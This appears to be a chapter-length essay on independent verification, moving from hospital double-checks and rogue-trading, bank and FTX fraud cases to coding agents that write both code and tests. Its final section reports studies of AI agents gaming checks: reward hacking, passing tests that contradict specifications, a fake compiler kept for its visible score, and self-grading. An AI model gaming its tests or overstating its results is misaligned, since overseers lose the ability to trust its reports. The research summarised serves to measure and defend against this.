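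### Primed and independent checks in hospitals

Banks rarely know which answers were wrong, so they cannot easily measure how often a checker accepts a wrong one. Hospitals can measure this because an observer can compare the medicine a patient receives with the doctor's order. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines, and the check can take two forms.

Suppose a doctor orders 2 ml of a drug and the first nurse draws up 3 ml by mistake. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order and works out the dose before looking at the syringe. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says, "Two millilitres, as ordered." The second nurse then expects to see 2 ml and may well misread the 3 ml in the syringe as 2 ml.

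*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study in which Westbrook and colleagues observed how nurses checked. More than 90% followed the rule requiring a second check, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, and primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. Counting signatures would have shown high compliance without showing that so few checks were independent.

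Such data suggest that a primed check adds little, but they include so few independent checks that they can hardly show how much an independent one would add. Another systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies it compared had not defined or measured whether the checks were independent. If those studies mostly tested primed checks, the weak result is to be expected, and the value of independent checks remains an open question.

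Some newer results are more favourable to double-checking, but none is conclusive. In the intensive-care study, 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions had omitted doses, and double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of omission. A missing dose may be easier to notice than a wrong one, even for a nurse primed by a colleague.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, compared units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug with units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs. Those that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting five or more errors a year (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.6). But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Units reported their own errors, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences between them, so units with more errors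 may have been quicker to adopt checks on high-risk drugs.

Nurses' reasons for primed checks resemble those given at the banks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, found that primed checking had developed to meet a rule that two nurses must sign. The nurses lacked the staff and time to do more, and some thought a second check was pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, staff typically found or avoided 6 of 8 problems but carried out only 1 of the 7 steps in the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose, which was the most common step.

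By this standard, the checks at Société Générale and UBS were primed. The clerk saw a difference, asked the trader what it meant, and then judged whether his answer was plausible. An independent checker would have asked the supposed counterparty what trades it had with the bank before anyone heard Kerviel's explanation. The hospital figures may overstate how well primed checks work in banks, because a nurse who primes a colleague is usually trying to be right, whereas Kerviel and Adoboli chose their explanations to satisfy the person asking.

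### What the banks and regulators changed

Within days of finding the fraud, Société Générale began adding the controls it had lacked. PwC reviewed the first ten measures and called progress "mixed". The table shows six of the ten.

| Control | State on 30 April 2008 |
|---|---|
| Confirm trades within the group | In place, though some records of the checks needed improvement |
| Review cancelled and altered trades | In place for equities; for fixed income, alterations were only partly covered |
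| Verify trades with deferred start dates | In place for equities; not for fixed income, partly because staff had a large backlog of unreconciled trades |
| Limit the total size of positions, without netting | In place for fixed income; technical faults delayed it in equities |
| Watch deposits and margin calls for each trading unit | Not in place, because of technical problems |
| Pass warnings up to senior staff | In place |

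PwC counted a control as in place if it was operating, was documented and left some trail for an auditor. The bank picked the parts of the business to be tested, which had 41% of the traders, because it judged the work there far enough advanced. PwC did not test whether the controls would catch another Kerviel. The fixed-income backlog shows how a new check can fail for lack of staff even when its purpose is clear.

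The bank also planned a new product control group to calculate trading profits independently of the traders and check whether the profits made sense. The group would take over tasks that were split between seven departments at the time, so a trader would have fewer separate teams to satisfy. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses* (Davies, 2008) put the cost of the whole programme at more than €100 million over two years.

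UBS offers the best evidence on whether such reforms work, and it is discouraging. In March 2008 the FSA published advice to all firms on rogue trading, which covered whether control staff were willing to challenge traders. UBS reviewed its defences that July. It found no weakness that a trader could exploit over a long period, but found that reports on cancelled trades were ineffective, that supervisors lacked good information, and that control staff were weak at challenging traders. UBS also suggested a special review of the ETF business. The FSA was satisfied with the bank's proposals.

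In December 2010 a follow-up review concluded that a new computer system had dealt with the first two problems, and communication and training with the third. It also judged the ETF review unnecessary because internal auditors had recently covered the desk. By then Adoboli had been using concealment methods for two years, though on a much smaller scale. UBS had accepted training as evidence that staff would challenge traders, and nine months later its staff were still accepting Adoboli's word. UBS's internal auditors could similarly close issues they graded as medium risk on evidence that someone had acted, without testing the result.

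After the loss, UBS withheld or took back more than £34 million in pay from the people responsible and began another programme of reforms. According to Family Wealth Report's *FSA Fines UBS, Swiss Regulator Keeps Bank Under Watch*, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, wanted an auditor to check whether the reforms had worked and was considering whether UBS should hold more capital against such failures.

A better test would be for a bank to plant false trades in its own systems, as the opioid simulation planted errors in a mock ward, and count how many its staff checked against an outside source. Société Générale planned something close to this, with a team of about 20 people who Mustier said would test whether the bank's systems could resist fraud. The results would be meaningful only if the clerks did not know which trades were false and the test continued after somebody gave them a good explanation.

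## Collusion, shared passwords and orders from above

Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS spent much of their time inventing answers for clerks who could have exposed them. A wrongdoer does not need to do this if the clerk is colluding with him, if he has the clerk's password, or if both take orders from someone who wants the records falsified.

### Four traders at National Australia Bank

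On 13 January 2004 National Australia Bank announced an estimated loss of A$180 million on currency options. Rajwade recalled in a newspaper column that its managers had a "high level of confidence" that the loss would go no higher, but two weeks later the figure was A$360 million. Luke Duffy, who ran the options desk, and three of his traders, David Bullen, Gianni Gray and Vince Ficarra, had been hiding losses. The accounting firm PwC investigated for the bank, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the banking regulator, made its own inquiry.

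The desk held a large position in US dollars in late 2003, when the US dollar fell by about ten cents against the Australian dollar. According to Finance Train's *Case Study*, a summary of PwC's findings, the traders recorded genuine trades incorrectly, entered false ones, and valued their positions at the wrong rates, as John Rusnak had done at Allfirst.

The traders could hide incorrect prices because the desk's books closed for the day at about eight in the morning, before the back office's cut-off for checking trades. If the desk had bought US$100 million for A$135 million, a trader could record the price as A$130 million just before eight, and the books would close with a false profit of A$5 million. A few minutes later he could correct the price, so that it matched the other bank's confirmation when the back office compared them. He would have to do something similar the next morning.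 The traders went undetected for up to three months, according to PwC's findings as reported in The Irish Times' *NAB traders exploited loopholes*.

False internal deals lasted longer. The traders entered only their own side of a supposed trade with another desk of the bank. A clerk looking for the matching entry would have found none, but by late 2003 the back office had stopped checking internal deals. By 12 January 2004 the desk's computer system contained false trades with a reported value of A$185 million. UBS's risk system still accepted one-sided internal trades in 2011, seven years after PwC and APRA published their findings.

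None of the four conspirators was a checker, so their collusion did not by itself defeat any formal control. A back office that still checked internal deals would have found the false ones however many traders were involved. Collusion did remove the informal scrutiny of colleagues on the same desk, who usually know the real position, and of the head of the desk, who answers for its results. It would also have weakened compulsory leave, because when one of the four was away another could make the morning's entries.

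The managers above the desk did little to stop the scheme, though they were not part of it. PwC found that the desk had broken its risk limits over two years with management's approval, according to Risk.net's *NAB publishes report on options losses*. APRA criticised "complacent and unquestioning line managers" who ignored signals from the bank's risk system, Risk.net wrote in *NAB releases Apra report*. The daily profit figures were little help because the front and back offices used different systems whose figures often differed, and staff reconciled profit with the ledger only once a month.

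Junior employees eventually went to management, and Finextra's *NAB purges staff as PwC rogue trading report slams systems and culture* credits them with uncovering the losses. NAB dismissed the four traders and their direct supervisor, and the chairman and chief executive also left.

In a letter released by the Parliament of Australia, one director, Catherine Walter, told the board that it could not present PwC's report as independent. PwC was working for the board whose oversight was in question, so her objection applies mainly to the report's findings about the people at the top. APRA's separate inquiry reached many of the same conclusions about the traders and the controls.

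The four traders' bonuses for the 2003 financial year totalled A$790,000, according to *NAB to reopen options desk*. The same false profits supported every bonus, so nobody on the desk had to bribe anybody.

### What it costs to buy a checker

A trader who faces a working back office may have to pay it to stay silent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), by the economist Jean Tirole, analyzes when such a payment is possible. The model has an owner, a worker and a supervisor. The worker knows whether his job is easy or hard but the owner does not, so a worker with an easy job can pretend it is hard and collect extra pay. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof that the job is easy. She can show it to the owner or claim to have found nothing, but she cannot forge it.

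If the proof would cost the worker $1,000, he will offer the supervisor up to $1,000 to suppress it. If she is on a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to refuse. The owner must therefore either pay her at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to suppress it, or change the worker's pay so that pretending earns him less, which leaves him less to offer.

The same reasoning applies to the purchasing clerk who bills the furniture maker for timber that never arrives. Suppose he wants the foreman to sign for one false delivery worth $8,000. There is a 5% chance that somebody else will discover the fraud. If so, the clerk loses a job worth $40,000 to him and the foreman loses one worth $32,000. Suppose also that each dollar of a bribe is worth only 80 cents to the foreman because he has to hide it. Tirole used a similar discount in later work with Jean-Jacques Laffont.

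The foreman's risk costs him 5% of $32,000, or $1,600, so he needs a bribe of at least $2,000. The clerk's own risk costs him $2,000, so he will pay up to $6,000. Any bribe between those figures leaves both men better off. In general, a bribe can work if

*k*(*G* − *pC*) > *pF* + *R*

where *G* is the gain from the fraud, *p* the chance of discovery, *C* and *F* what the clerk and the foreman lose if that happens, *k* the value to the foreman of a bribed dollar, and *R* any reward the company pays him for reporting the clerk. The table changes one thing at a time.

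| Change at the furniture maker | Least the signers will accept | Most the clerk will pay | Can a bribe work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| The chance of discovery rises to 12% | $4,800 | $3,200 | No |
| The company pays the foreman $4,000 for proof of a false delivery | $7,000 | $6,000 | No |
| The foreman can sign only for deliveries up to $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 | No |
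| The storekeeper must also sign, on the same terms | $4,000 | $6,000 | Yes |

Adding a second signature is the most familiar of these remedies, but it fails here because the clerk can afford to bribe both signers. It works if the extra conspirator makes a leak more likely. At a 7% chance of discovery, the two signers would want $5,600 between them, but the clerk would pay no more than $5,200.

Rewards have drawbacks that the table does not show. A foreman who reports a monthly fraud gives up every future bribe as well as the present one, so a single reward of $4,000 might not tempt him. The supervisor in Tirole's model cannot forge evidence, but a real foreman might plant a false delivery note and claim the reward for finding it. The company would need to check his proof against something he did not control.

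The model also assumes that conspirators keep their bargain, which makes collusion look easier than it is. A clerk who has bribed a foreman cannot go to court if the foreman takes the money and reports him. He has to trust the foreman, usually because they have dealt with each other before and expect to do so again. Job rotation breaks up that relationship even if the new foreman is no more honest than the old one.

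### Experiments with pairs

Many people will cheat together with much less calculation than Tirole's conspirators, who weigh costs and benefits. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, had pairs of people roll dice for money. The first player rolled in private and reported a number. The second player saw that number, rolled in private and also reported a number. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so two sixes paid €6 each. Otherwise neither earned anything.

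Honest pairs would match in one round in six, or about 17%. The pairs reported a match in about 82% of rounds. The experimenters could not see individual rolls, so they could not tell who had lied, but chance could not produce such a high rate. People who rolled both dice alone and kept the winnings also lied often, reporting matches in about 55% of rounds.

When a lie benefited only the other player, the rate of matches fell to about 42%. This drop supports making a checker's pay independent of the results she checks. But 42% is still well above 17%, which means that some people lied for a partner without gaining anything themselves.

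*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) studied bribery more directly. The "four-eyes principle" requires two people to take a decision together. In a standard bribery game, one participant can offer money to another who plays an official, and the official can return the favour at other people's expense. Schickora compared officials who decided alone with pairs who exchanged messages and decided together. The pairs were more corrupt, and in their messages arguments about profit tended to crowd out arguments about the people who would be hurt.

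These results are evidence against relying on one kind of second person, a colleague with the same job and the same share in the proceeds, which more or less describes Duffy's desk. They are much weaker evidence about the foreman. He does a different job and gains nothing from the clerk's false invoice unless the clerk pays him. A stocktake might also expose him later, whereas the dice players knew that nobody could ever check a roll.

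*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib and colleagues, 2021) supports this with a larger body of evidence, pooling 123 sets of results on people who could lie together, with 10,923 participants and 87,771 decisions. Groups lied more when the financial incentives were higher, as Tirole's model would predict, and when no third party suffered. Participants also lied more when their partners did and as a task went on, which is some support for moving people between posts. The laboratory figures probably overstate how often pairs of employees would cheat, because people lied less in field studies than in laboratories and anyone stealing from an employer knows that there is a victim.

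### One officer with two passwords

A second person can give up her control without dishonest intent. In *A midnight arrest and the anatomy of a bank fraud*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) describes a young officer, whom he calls Vivek, at a busy Mumbai branch of an Indian public-sector bank. He does not name the bank, so the details rest on his account. Vivek worked hard, and the branch head came to depend on him to finish the day's reports on time. She gave him her login and password so he could.

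The bank's software applied maker-checker, but Vivek had two logins, so he could both enter and approve a payment. He allegedly took ₹16 crore (160 million rupees) over three years, mostly from accounts whose owners rarely looked at them. He moved money out of dormant accounts, which have had no customer transactions for more than two years. He also cashed in fixed deposits early, using receipts that elderly customers had left with him, and sent the proceeds to his own accounts at other banks.

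No internal or external audit found anything in those three years. The system recorded the user ID behind every step, and his payments would have shown two different IDs, as the rule required, so an auditor looking for a missing approval would not have found one. It might have been more effective to compare the branch head's logins with the hours she was at work, or to ask her whether she remembered approving the payments.

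Vivek never took leave until his father fell ill. The colleague who covered his desk noticed unusual withdrawals from dormant accounts and followed the money to other banks. Vivek confessed in custody and said he had lost everything on betting apps. Rita Crundwell's thefts from Dixon also came to light when a colleague covered for her.

In a second column, *Trusted, trained and sometimes a threat*, Bandyopadhyay (2026) recommends that banks require a fingerprint or similar biometric check at login, stop the same identity from both entering and approving a transaction, and end any session left idle for about 15 minutes. These measures would have prevented Vivek from approving payments while the branch head was elsewhere, but they would not have made her read what she approved. She lent her password because reports were due and she had too much to do, and a manager in that position may put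 her finger on the reader whenever a trusted colleague asks. The bank would also have to reduce the workload or have someone at another branch approve withdrawals from dormant accounts.

It is hard to say how common such cases are. Bandyopadhyay reports that frauds involving bank staff fell from 2,624 in the 2021 financial year to 1,935 in 2025, about 8% of all reported bank frauds, and suggests that the existing controls are working. But the count, like the fraud examiners' survey, leaves out undetected frauds. Duvvuru (2026), in *Bank fraud*, cites industry estimates that insiders take part in 35–40% of Indian bank fraud cases. Neither writer explains the gap. Banks may count a case as staff fraud only if an employee led it, or they may often fail to identify the employee who helped.

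### Override at FTX

Vivek needed his manager's password to get past the second approval. The head of a company can simply order the change.

FTX.com was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang founded both the exchange and Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on it. The group went bankrupt in November 2022, and a new chief executive, John Ray, investigated what had happened. The bankruptcy court later appointed an examiner to review the various investigations. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary 2024) relies heavily on work by the new management's lawyers, including a firm that had advised FTX before its collapse, and recommends a further inquiry into part of that firm's earlier work. But prosecutors had already proved the central facts at a criminal trial.

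Ordinary customers of FTX.com had to keep enough collateral to cover their losses, and the software automatically closed their positions if they fell short. The code exempted Alameda, which could run a negative balance and had a $65 billion credit line. These privileges began in July 2019, according to The Block's *‘Hubris’, hot wallets and missing millions* (2023), an account of Ray's first report, although Bankman-Fried told the public that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". The Block later reported that Ray's second report put the total owed to customers at about $8.7 billion. Alameda's credit line was more than seven times that amount.

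FTX also directed customers to send deposits to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money on investments, property, political donations and repayments of its own loans. Executives later produced a backdated agreement that made Alameda FTX's payment agent, to explain why it held the cash.

Alameda and FTX.com were separate companies on paper, and Alameda had its own chief executives, the last of whom was Caroline Ellison. But the group consisted of chains of companies "all under the ultimate control of Mr Bankman-Fried", according to Ray's first report, quoted in The National (2023). It had no internal auditors and, in practice, no board supervision. Wang and the head of engineering, Nishad Singh, were two of the few people who understood the software, and they took direction from Bankman-Fried, who owned Alameda. Clark and Wilson's rules would have required an independent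 person to certify a change like Alameda's exemption before anyone could use it.

The records were too poor for a conventional check anyway. Staff requested or approved tens of millions of dollars of spending with emojis in a chat program. Bankman-Fried wrote that Alameda was "unauditable", and added, "We sometimes find $50m of assets lying around that we lost track of". Ray reconstructed much of what happened from the software, the databases and millions of pages of documents.

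Wang, Singh and Ellison pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison after finding that customers had lost about $8 billion.

### What FTX paid people who complained

Several people inside FTX did raise concerns. Lawyers for the new management found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers, and concluded that FTX's own lawyers had not properly investigated what they alleged. Cleary describes several of the cases without naming the people:

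- A lawyer at Alameda raised concerns that included its handling of customers' money without a licence. Daniel Friedberg, Alameda's general counsel, dismissed the lawyer, who received $2 million after less than three months in the job.
- An executive at the American exchange, FTX.US, wrote to Bankman-Fried that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested that he apologise. He resigned in September 2022 with a settlement worth more than $16 million.
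- An employee who alleged insider trading and market manipulation got $1.8 million after less than two months. FTX then hired the employee's lawyers for five years at more than $200,000 a month, and before the bankruptcy they produced one memorandum, three pages long.

FTX's new management has sued Friedberg over these and other matters, and the court had not ruled when Cleary reported. Companies also settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, so a payment does not prove that a complaint was true or that the company meant to buy silence. But the payments are consistent with Tirole's analysis. They came to about 0.3% of what customers lost, and the people deciding whether to make them were spending the company's money.

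Other lawyers knew that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation. Can Sun, general counsel of the company behind FTX.com, learned of the exemption in August or September 2022, and Ryne Miller, his counterpart at FTX.US, learned of it that summer. Both investigations and Sun's testimony indicate that neither knew it allowed Alameda to withdraw customers' money. Singh told Sun this on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy. Alameda's balance on the exchange would have raised the question earlier, but any request for it would have gone to the executives who had arranged the exemption.

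A company controlled by one person therefore needs someone to receive complaints whom that person cannot dismiss or pay off. Ray (2022) told Congress that a new independent board, chaired by a former federal judge, was overseeing the bankruptcy. At a company that has not yet collapsed, staff usually have to complain to someone outside it. According to Bandyopadhyay, industry estimates suggest that about 40% of staff frauds at Indian banks are discovered through anonymous hotlines, though a hotline that sent complaints to someone like Friedberg would be of little use.

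Since 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has also been able to pay informants 10–30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. This comes close to Tirole's solution, since the reward rises with the size of the case and the wrongdoer does not control it. But the reward is uncertain and slow to arrive. An FTX employee in 2022 would have had to compare a settlement offer with a share of whatever the commission might eventually recover from a company that was already short of billions.

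## AI agents that write both the code and its tests

Nobody independent had to approve the change to FTX's software that exempted Alameda from liquidation. Many software teams now let a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software with little human help, both write the code and test it. The agent's test results are then like delivery notes written by the purchasing clerk who ordered the timber, except that they can mislead people without any dishonesty on the agent's part.

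### Working until the tests pass

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Suppose the owner of a car park asks a coding agent for a program that calculates charges. Her specification says the first hour is free, each further hour or part of an hour costs $3, and nobody pays more than $15 a day. She supplies a few tests, which check that a 45-minute stay costs nothing and a three-hour stay costs $6. These are called visible tests because the agent can see and run them while it works.

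The agent writes a program and runs the tests. If any fail, it revises the program and runs them again, typically stopping once everything passes. It often adds tests of its own. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found this common among several strong models, and warns that a test with a wrong expected answer can misdirect the repair.

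Passing the tests is weaker evidence that a program is right after many attempts than after one. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks on its first attempt and cannot solve the other 50 at all, and the tests catch 95% of wrong programs. With one attempt per task, 50 right programs and about 2.5 wrong ones pass, so 95% of the passing programs are right. If the agent instead tries 20 different wrong programs on each task it cannot solve, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About 32 wrong programs then pass along with the 50 right ones, so only 61% of the passing programs are right, even though the tests have not changed.

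Real agents learn from each failure, which helps them find correct programs but also programs that merely pass. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) argues that a test cannot count as unseen validation once its results have guided the repair. The owner could instead hold back a second set of tests and run it once at the end. If these hidden tests also caught 95% of wrong programs, and their misses were unrelated to those of the first set, fewer than two of the 32 would pass.

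### Exploitation, misreading and omission

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes three ways an agent's passing tests can mislead.

An agent **exploits the tests** when it writes a program that passes them but does not do what the specification asks. This is a form of reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting how work is graded instead of doing the work. If the agent can change the tests, duties are not segregated. If it can only read them, the tests are still evidence produced by someone else, but the agent can tailor its code to pass them, as a thief can plan around an accountant's checks.

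An agent that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misreading into both. Suppose a parking garage charges $15 a day, and a car arrives at six in the evening and leaves at ten the next morning. The owner means a calendar day, so she expects to charge $30. The agent takes "a day" to mean any 24 hours and writes a program that charges $15. Its test also expects $15, and the program passes. Because the code and the test rest on the same reading, passing is not independent evidence that the program does what the owner wants.

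**Omitting what the agent did not think of.** The agent reads the rule correctly and its program charges $30 for a stay past midnight, but the agent never tests that case. Months later somebody rewrites the calculation, the charge drops to $15 and every test still passes. Follow-up fails because nobody looked for the mismatch. Sion and April point out that the agent cannot see this weakness, since it chooses what to test "with the same attention that missed it".

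### The evaluation gap

The usual measure of how far passing tests overstate success is the evaluation gap:

evaluation gap = visible-test pass rate − hidden-test pass rate

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests try each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. In one run, an agent's database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It handled each kind of command alone but failed when one query combined several. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points.

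Sion and April use a stricter version, which compares the share of programs that pass every visible test with the share that pass every hidden test. A program that fails even one hidden test counts as a failure.

Hidden tests can also be wrong. In a pilot by Sion and April on 20 short programming problems, an agent failed the hidden tests on only one, and those tests required something the specification had not settled. The opposite error, in which hidden tests pass faulty code, is harder to spot. If the owner of the car park writes her hidden tests from the same misreading as the agent, the gap is zero even though both are wrong.

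Omission alone produces no gap, because the program is correct. To measure omission, a researcher has to break the program deliberately and see whether the tests catch it.

### Forty-six planted faults

Sion and April did this in their main experiment. They had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services, for documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. Each came with a specification of ten requirements, a few visible tests and 27 to 39 hidden ones. The researchers wrote the materials for the first service. Two models with no other part in the study wrote those for the other two, so that the result would not rest only on faults the researchers had designed.

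The builder, the agent that wrote each program, also wrote its own tests and had up to five rounds to make everything pass. Five runs on each service produced 15 programs, and all of them passed every visible and hidden test, so the evaluation gap was zero.

The researchers then used 46 seeded faults, which are small deliberate errors in a correct reference version of each service. The hidden tests catch all of these faults, and the visible tests catch none. The researchers wanted to find out how many the builder's own tests would catch, and whether a separate verifier would catch more.

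The verifier was usually the same model as the builder, run in a fresh context without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. In the full version, it first wrote tests from the specification alone, and the researchers froze them. It then read the program and added more tests. It could not repair anything, and the builder never saw its tests.

| Who wrote the tests | When that agent saw the program | Planted faults caught |
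|---|---|---|
| The builder | While writing it | 85.1% |
| Fresh verifier, specification only | Never | 90.6% |
| Fresh verifier, program and specification together | From the start | 93.7% |
| Fresh verifier, two phases | After writing its first tests | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model (GPT-5.5), two phases | After writing its first tests | 85.1% |

The percentages are averages over the three services. On individual faults, the two-phase verifier did better than the builder on 11, worse on one and equally well on 34. If each were equally likely to do better on the 12 untied faults, a split at least this uneven would occur about six times in a thousand. But seven of the 11 faults on which the verifier did better were in the booking service, and on equipment loans the builder and the fresh verifiers of the same model all caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

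In the payments service, each payment request carries an identifier so that a customer who sends it twice pays only once. The specification ties the identifier to the customer rather than to the login session. The builder programmed this correctly every time but never tested the case where a customer logs in again and retries. In all five runs, its tests missed a planted fault that tied the identifier to the session, as well as a similar fault elsewhere in the service. The fresh verifier caught these two faults in six of ten opportunities.

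A fresh context also helped verifiers notice gaps in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points in one specification open, such as whether a payment code may be blank. Claude verifiers that wrote tests before seeing the program asked about some of these points. The builder never did, and neither did the verifier that had the program from the start. A finished program handles every open point in some way, so a verifier that has read it may not notice that the specification left the point open. The second nurse in a primed check is in a similar position. But the verifier that read the program from the start still caught slightly more faults than the one that never saw it, so seeing the program did not make its tests worse overall.

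Using a model from a different company did not help. GPT-5.5 caught no more faults than the builder. It did worse than the fresh Claude verifier on 13 faults and better on none. The experiment compares only one pair of models, so it cannot separate the effect of a different provider from a difference in ability or effort. GPT-5.5 processed about 70,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per program, compared with 126,000 for the Claude verifier.

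The researchers' test harness, the software that runs the tests, called every test without the inputs that some of them needed. Those tests crashed on every program, including the correct reference version, and accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. A company that released software only when every verifier test passed would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs under the two-phase verifier. With the harness fixed, it would still have blocked eight. If it also discarded tests that failed on the reference version, it would still have blocked two. The fix did not weaken the main result. The two-phase verifier caught 221 of 230 faults, counting each fault once per run, and the builder caught 196.

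A builder helped to expose the defect by replying that the errors arose because the verifier's tests were "called without their arguments". It left its program unchanged. Jérôme Kerviel also had an explanation for every mismatch, and the clerks at Société Générale accepted his explanations. The researchers checked the builder's explanation by running the same tests on the reference version, where they crashed too. This was proper follow-up, and it cleared the builder.

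The builder wrote no bad programs, so Sion and April could measure how often a verifier blocks good programs but not how often it stops bad ones. They think a strong builder and precise specifications may have suppressed exploitation and misreading, which other researchers have found on different tasks.

### Agents that passed without solving the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed existing tests to contradict the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could therefore pass only by departing from the specification. On bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed 2.9%.

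These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates are history. The experiments on working conditions have probably aged better, since they compare the same model under different rules:

- **Hiding the tests** cut the rate to almost zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- **Making the tests read-only** restored ordinary performance and stopped agents from changing the tests. It did not stop other kinds of exploitation, so separate hands helped but were not enough.
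- **Giving the agent a way to hand the task to a person** cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. This is a form of follow-up, because the agent can report a mismatch instead of removing it. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.
- **Stricter instructions** cut GPT-5's rate on one set of problems from over 85% to 1%, but left that of another OpenAI model, o3, at 33%.

Tests can contradict a specification in ordinary development, when a developer changes a rule and forgets to update an old test.

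The tests in SpecBench were sound, but agents still passed nearly all the visible ones while failing many hidden ones. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps, which their visible scores did not show.

In one run, an agent wrote a real compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, the agent produced a fake compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software that chose between versions compared only visible scores, so it kept the fake. A company that picks the best of several attempts by visible score can discard a better version in the same way.

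Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that most of the failing programs handled single features well but could not combine them, which may be harder. When they added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

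They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under continuous human supervision. It passed a public collection of more than 900 test programs, and on SpecBench it scored 97.8% on visible tests and 83.3% on hidden ones, failing about 50 of the 299 hidden tests. Almost all of those failures came from the 61 tests that contain invalid programs, which a compiler should reject. The public collection was good outside evidence because the agent had not written it. But it contains only valid programs, so it could not test whether the compiler rejects invalid ones, just as a check for invented sales does not find missing ones.

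Newer models still exploit their grading. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 38 research tasks with ordinary instructions. The models exploited the grading in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and in 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific piece of working software. On one task, every model that attempted it graded itself with an evaluation it had built. The kind of task explained far more of the variation in exploitation than the choice of model, which suggests that whoever designs the grading has more influence than whoever chooses the agent. An AI evaluator decided which attempts counted as exploitation, so the rates depend on its judgment.

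However, *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) used randomly generated tests to examine two compilers written entirely by coding agents, and found defects but no sign of reward hacking. The compilers relied on formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical guarantee, and that may have left less to exploit.

### What agents' own tests miss

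Misreading and omission are much better documented among current models than deliberate exploitation. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models 69 long projects in which each step built on the agent's earlier code. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run on a web page layout program, the agent passed every public test but gave the wrong size to "floats", the boxes that text flows around. Two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests.

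In another run, an agent reversed the order of two items in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although the published standard for the command was in its workspace and contradicted the test. Agents that succeeded on the same steps tended to compare their work with something independent, such as a public conformance test or the behaviour of the original program.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on extending features in stages, without telling them whether earlier stages had worked. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its own tests rarely went back to earlier stages. This was a failure of follow-up, similar to a clerk missing last month's false invoice by reconciling only this month's entries.

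Repeating the same kind of check does not help much. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) analysed 893 attempts at bug fixes by one model, Qwen3.6-27B. Even when the agent ran the test file that contained the hidden tests, 28% of the fixes that passed its check failed the hidden tests. Between 25% and 34% of the runs that passed the agent's own check had a faulty fix at that point, and only 2–6% later produced a correct one. That pattern fits a lasting cause of failure, like the forged delivery notes at the furniture maker.

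*Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports a similar problem with older models and tests from a specialised tool. Of the fixes that passed those tests, 50 of 229 by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 by GPT-4o failed the withheld tests.

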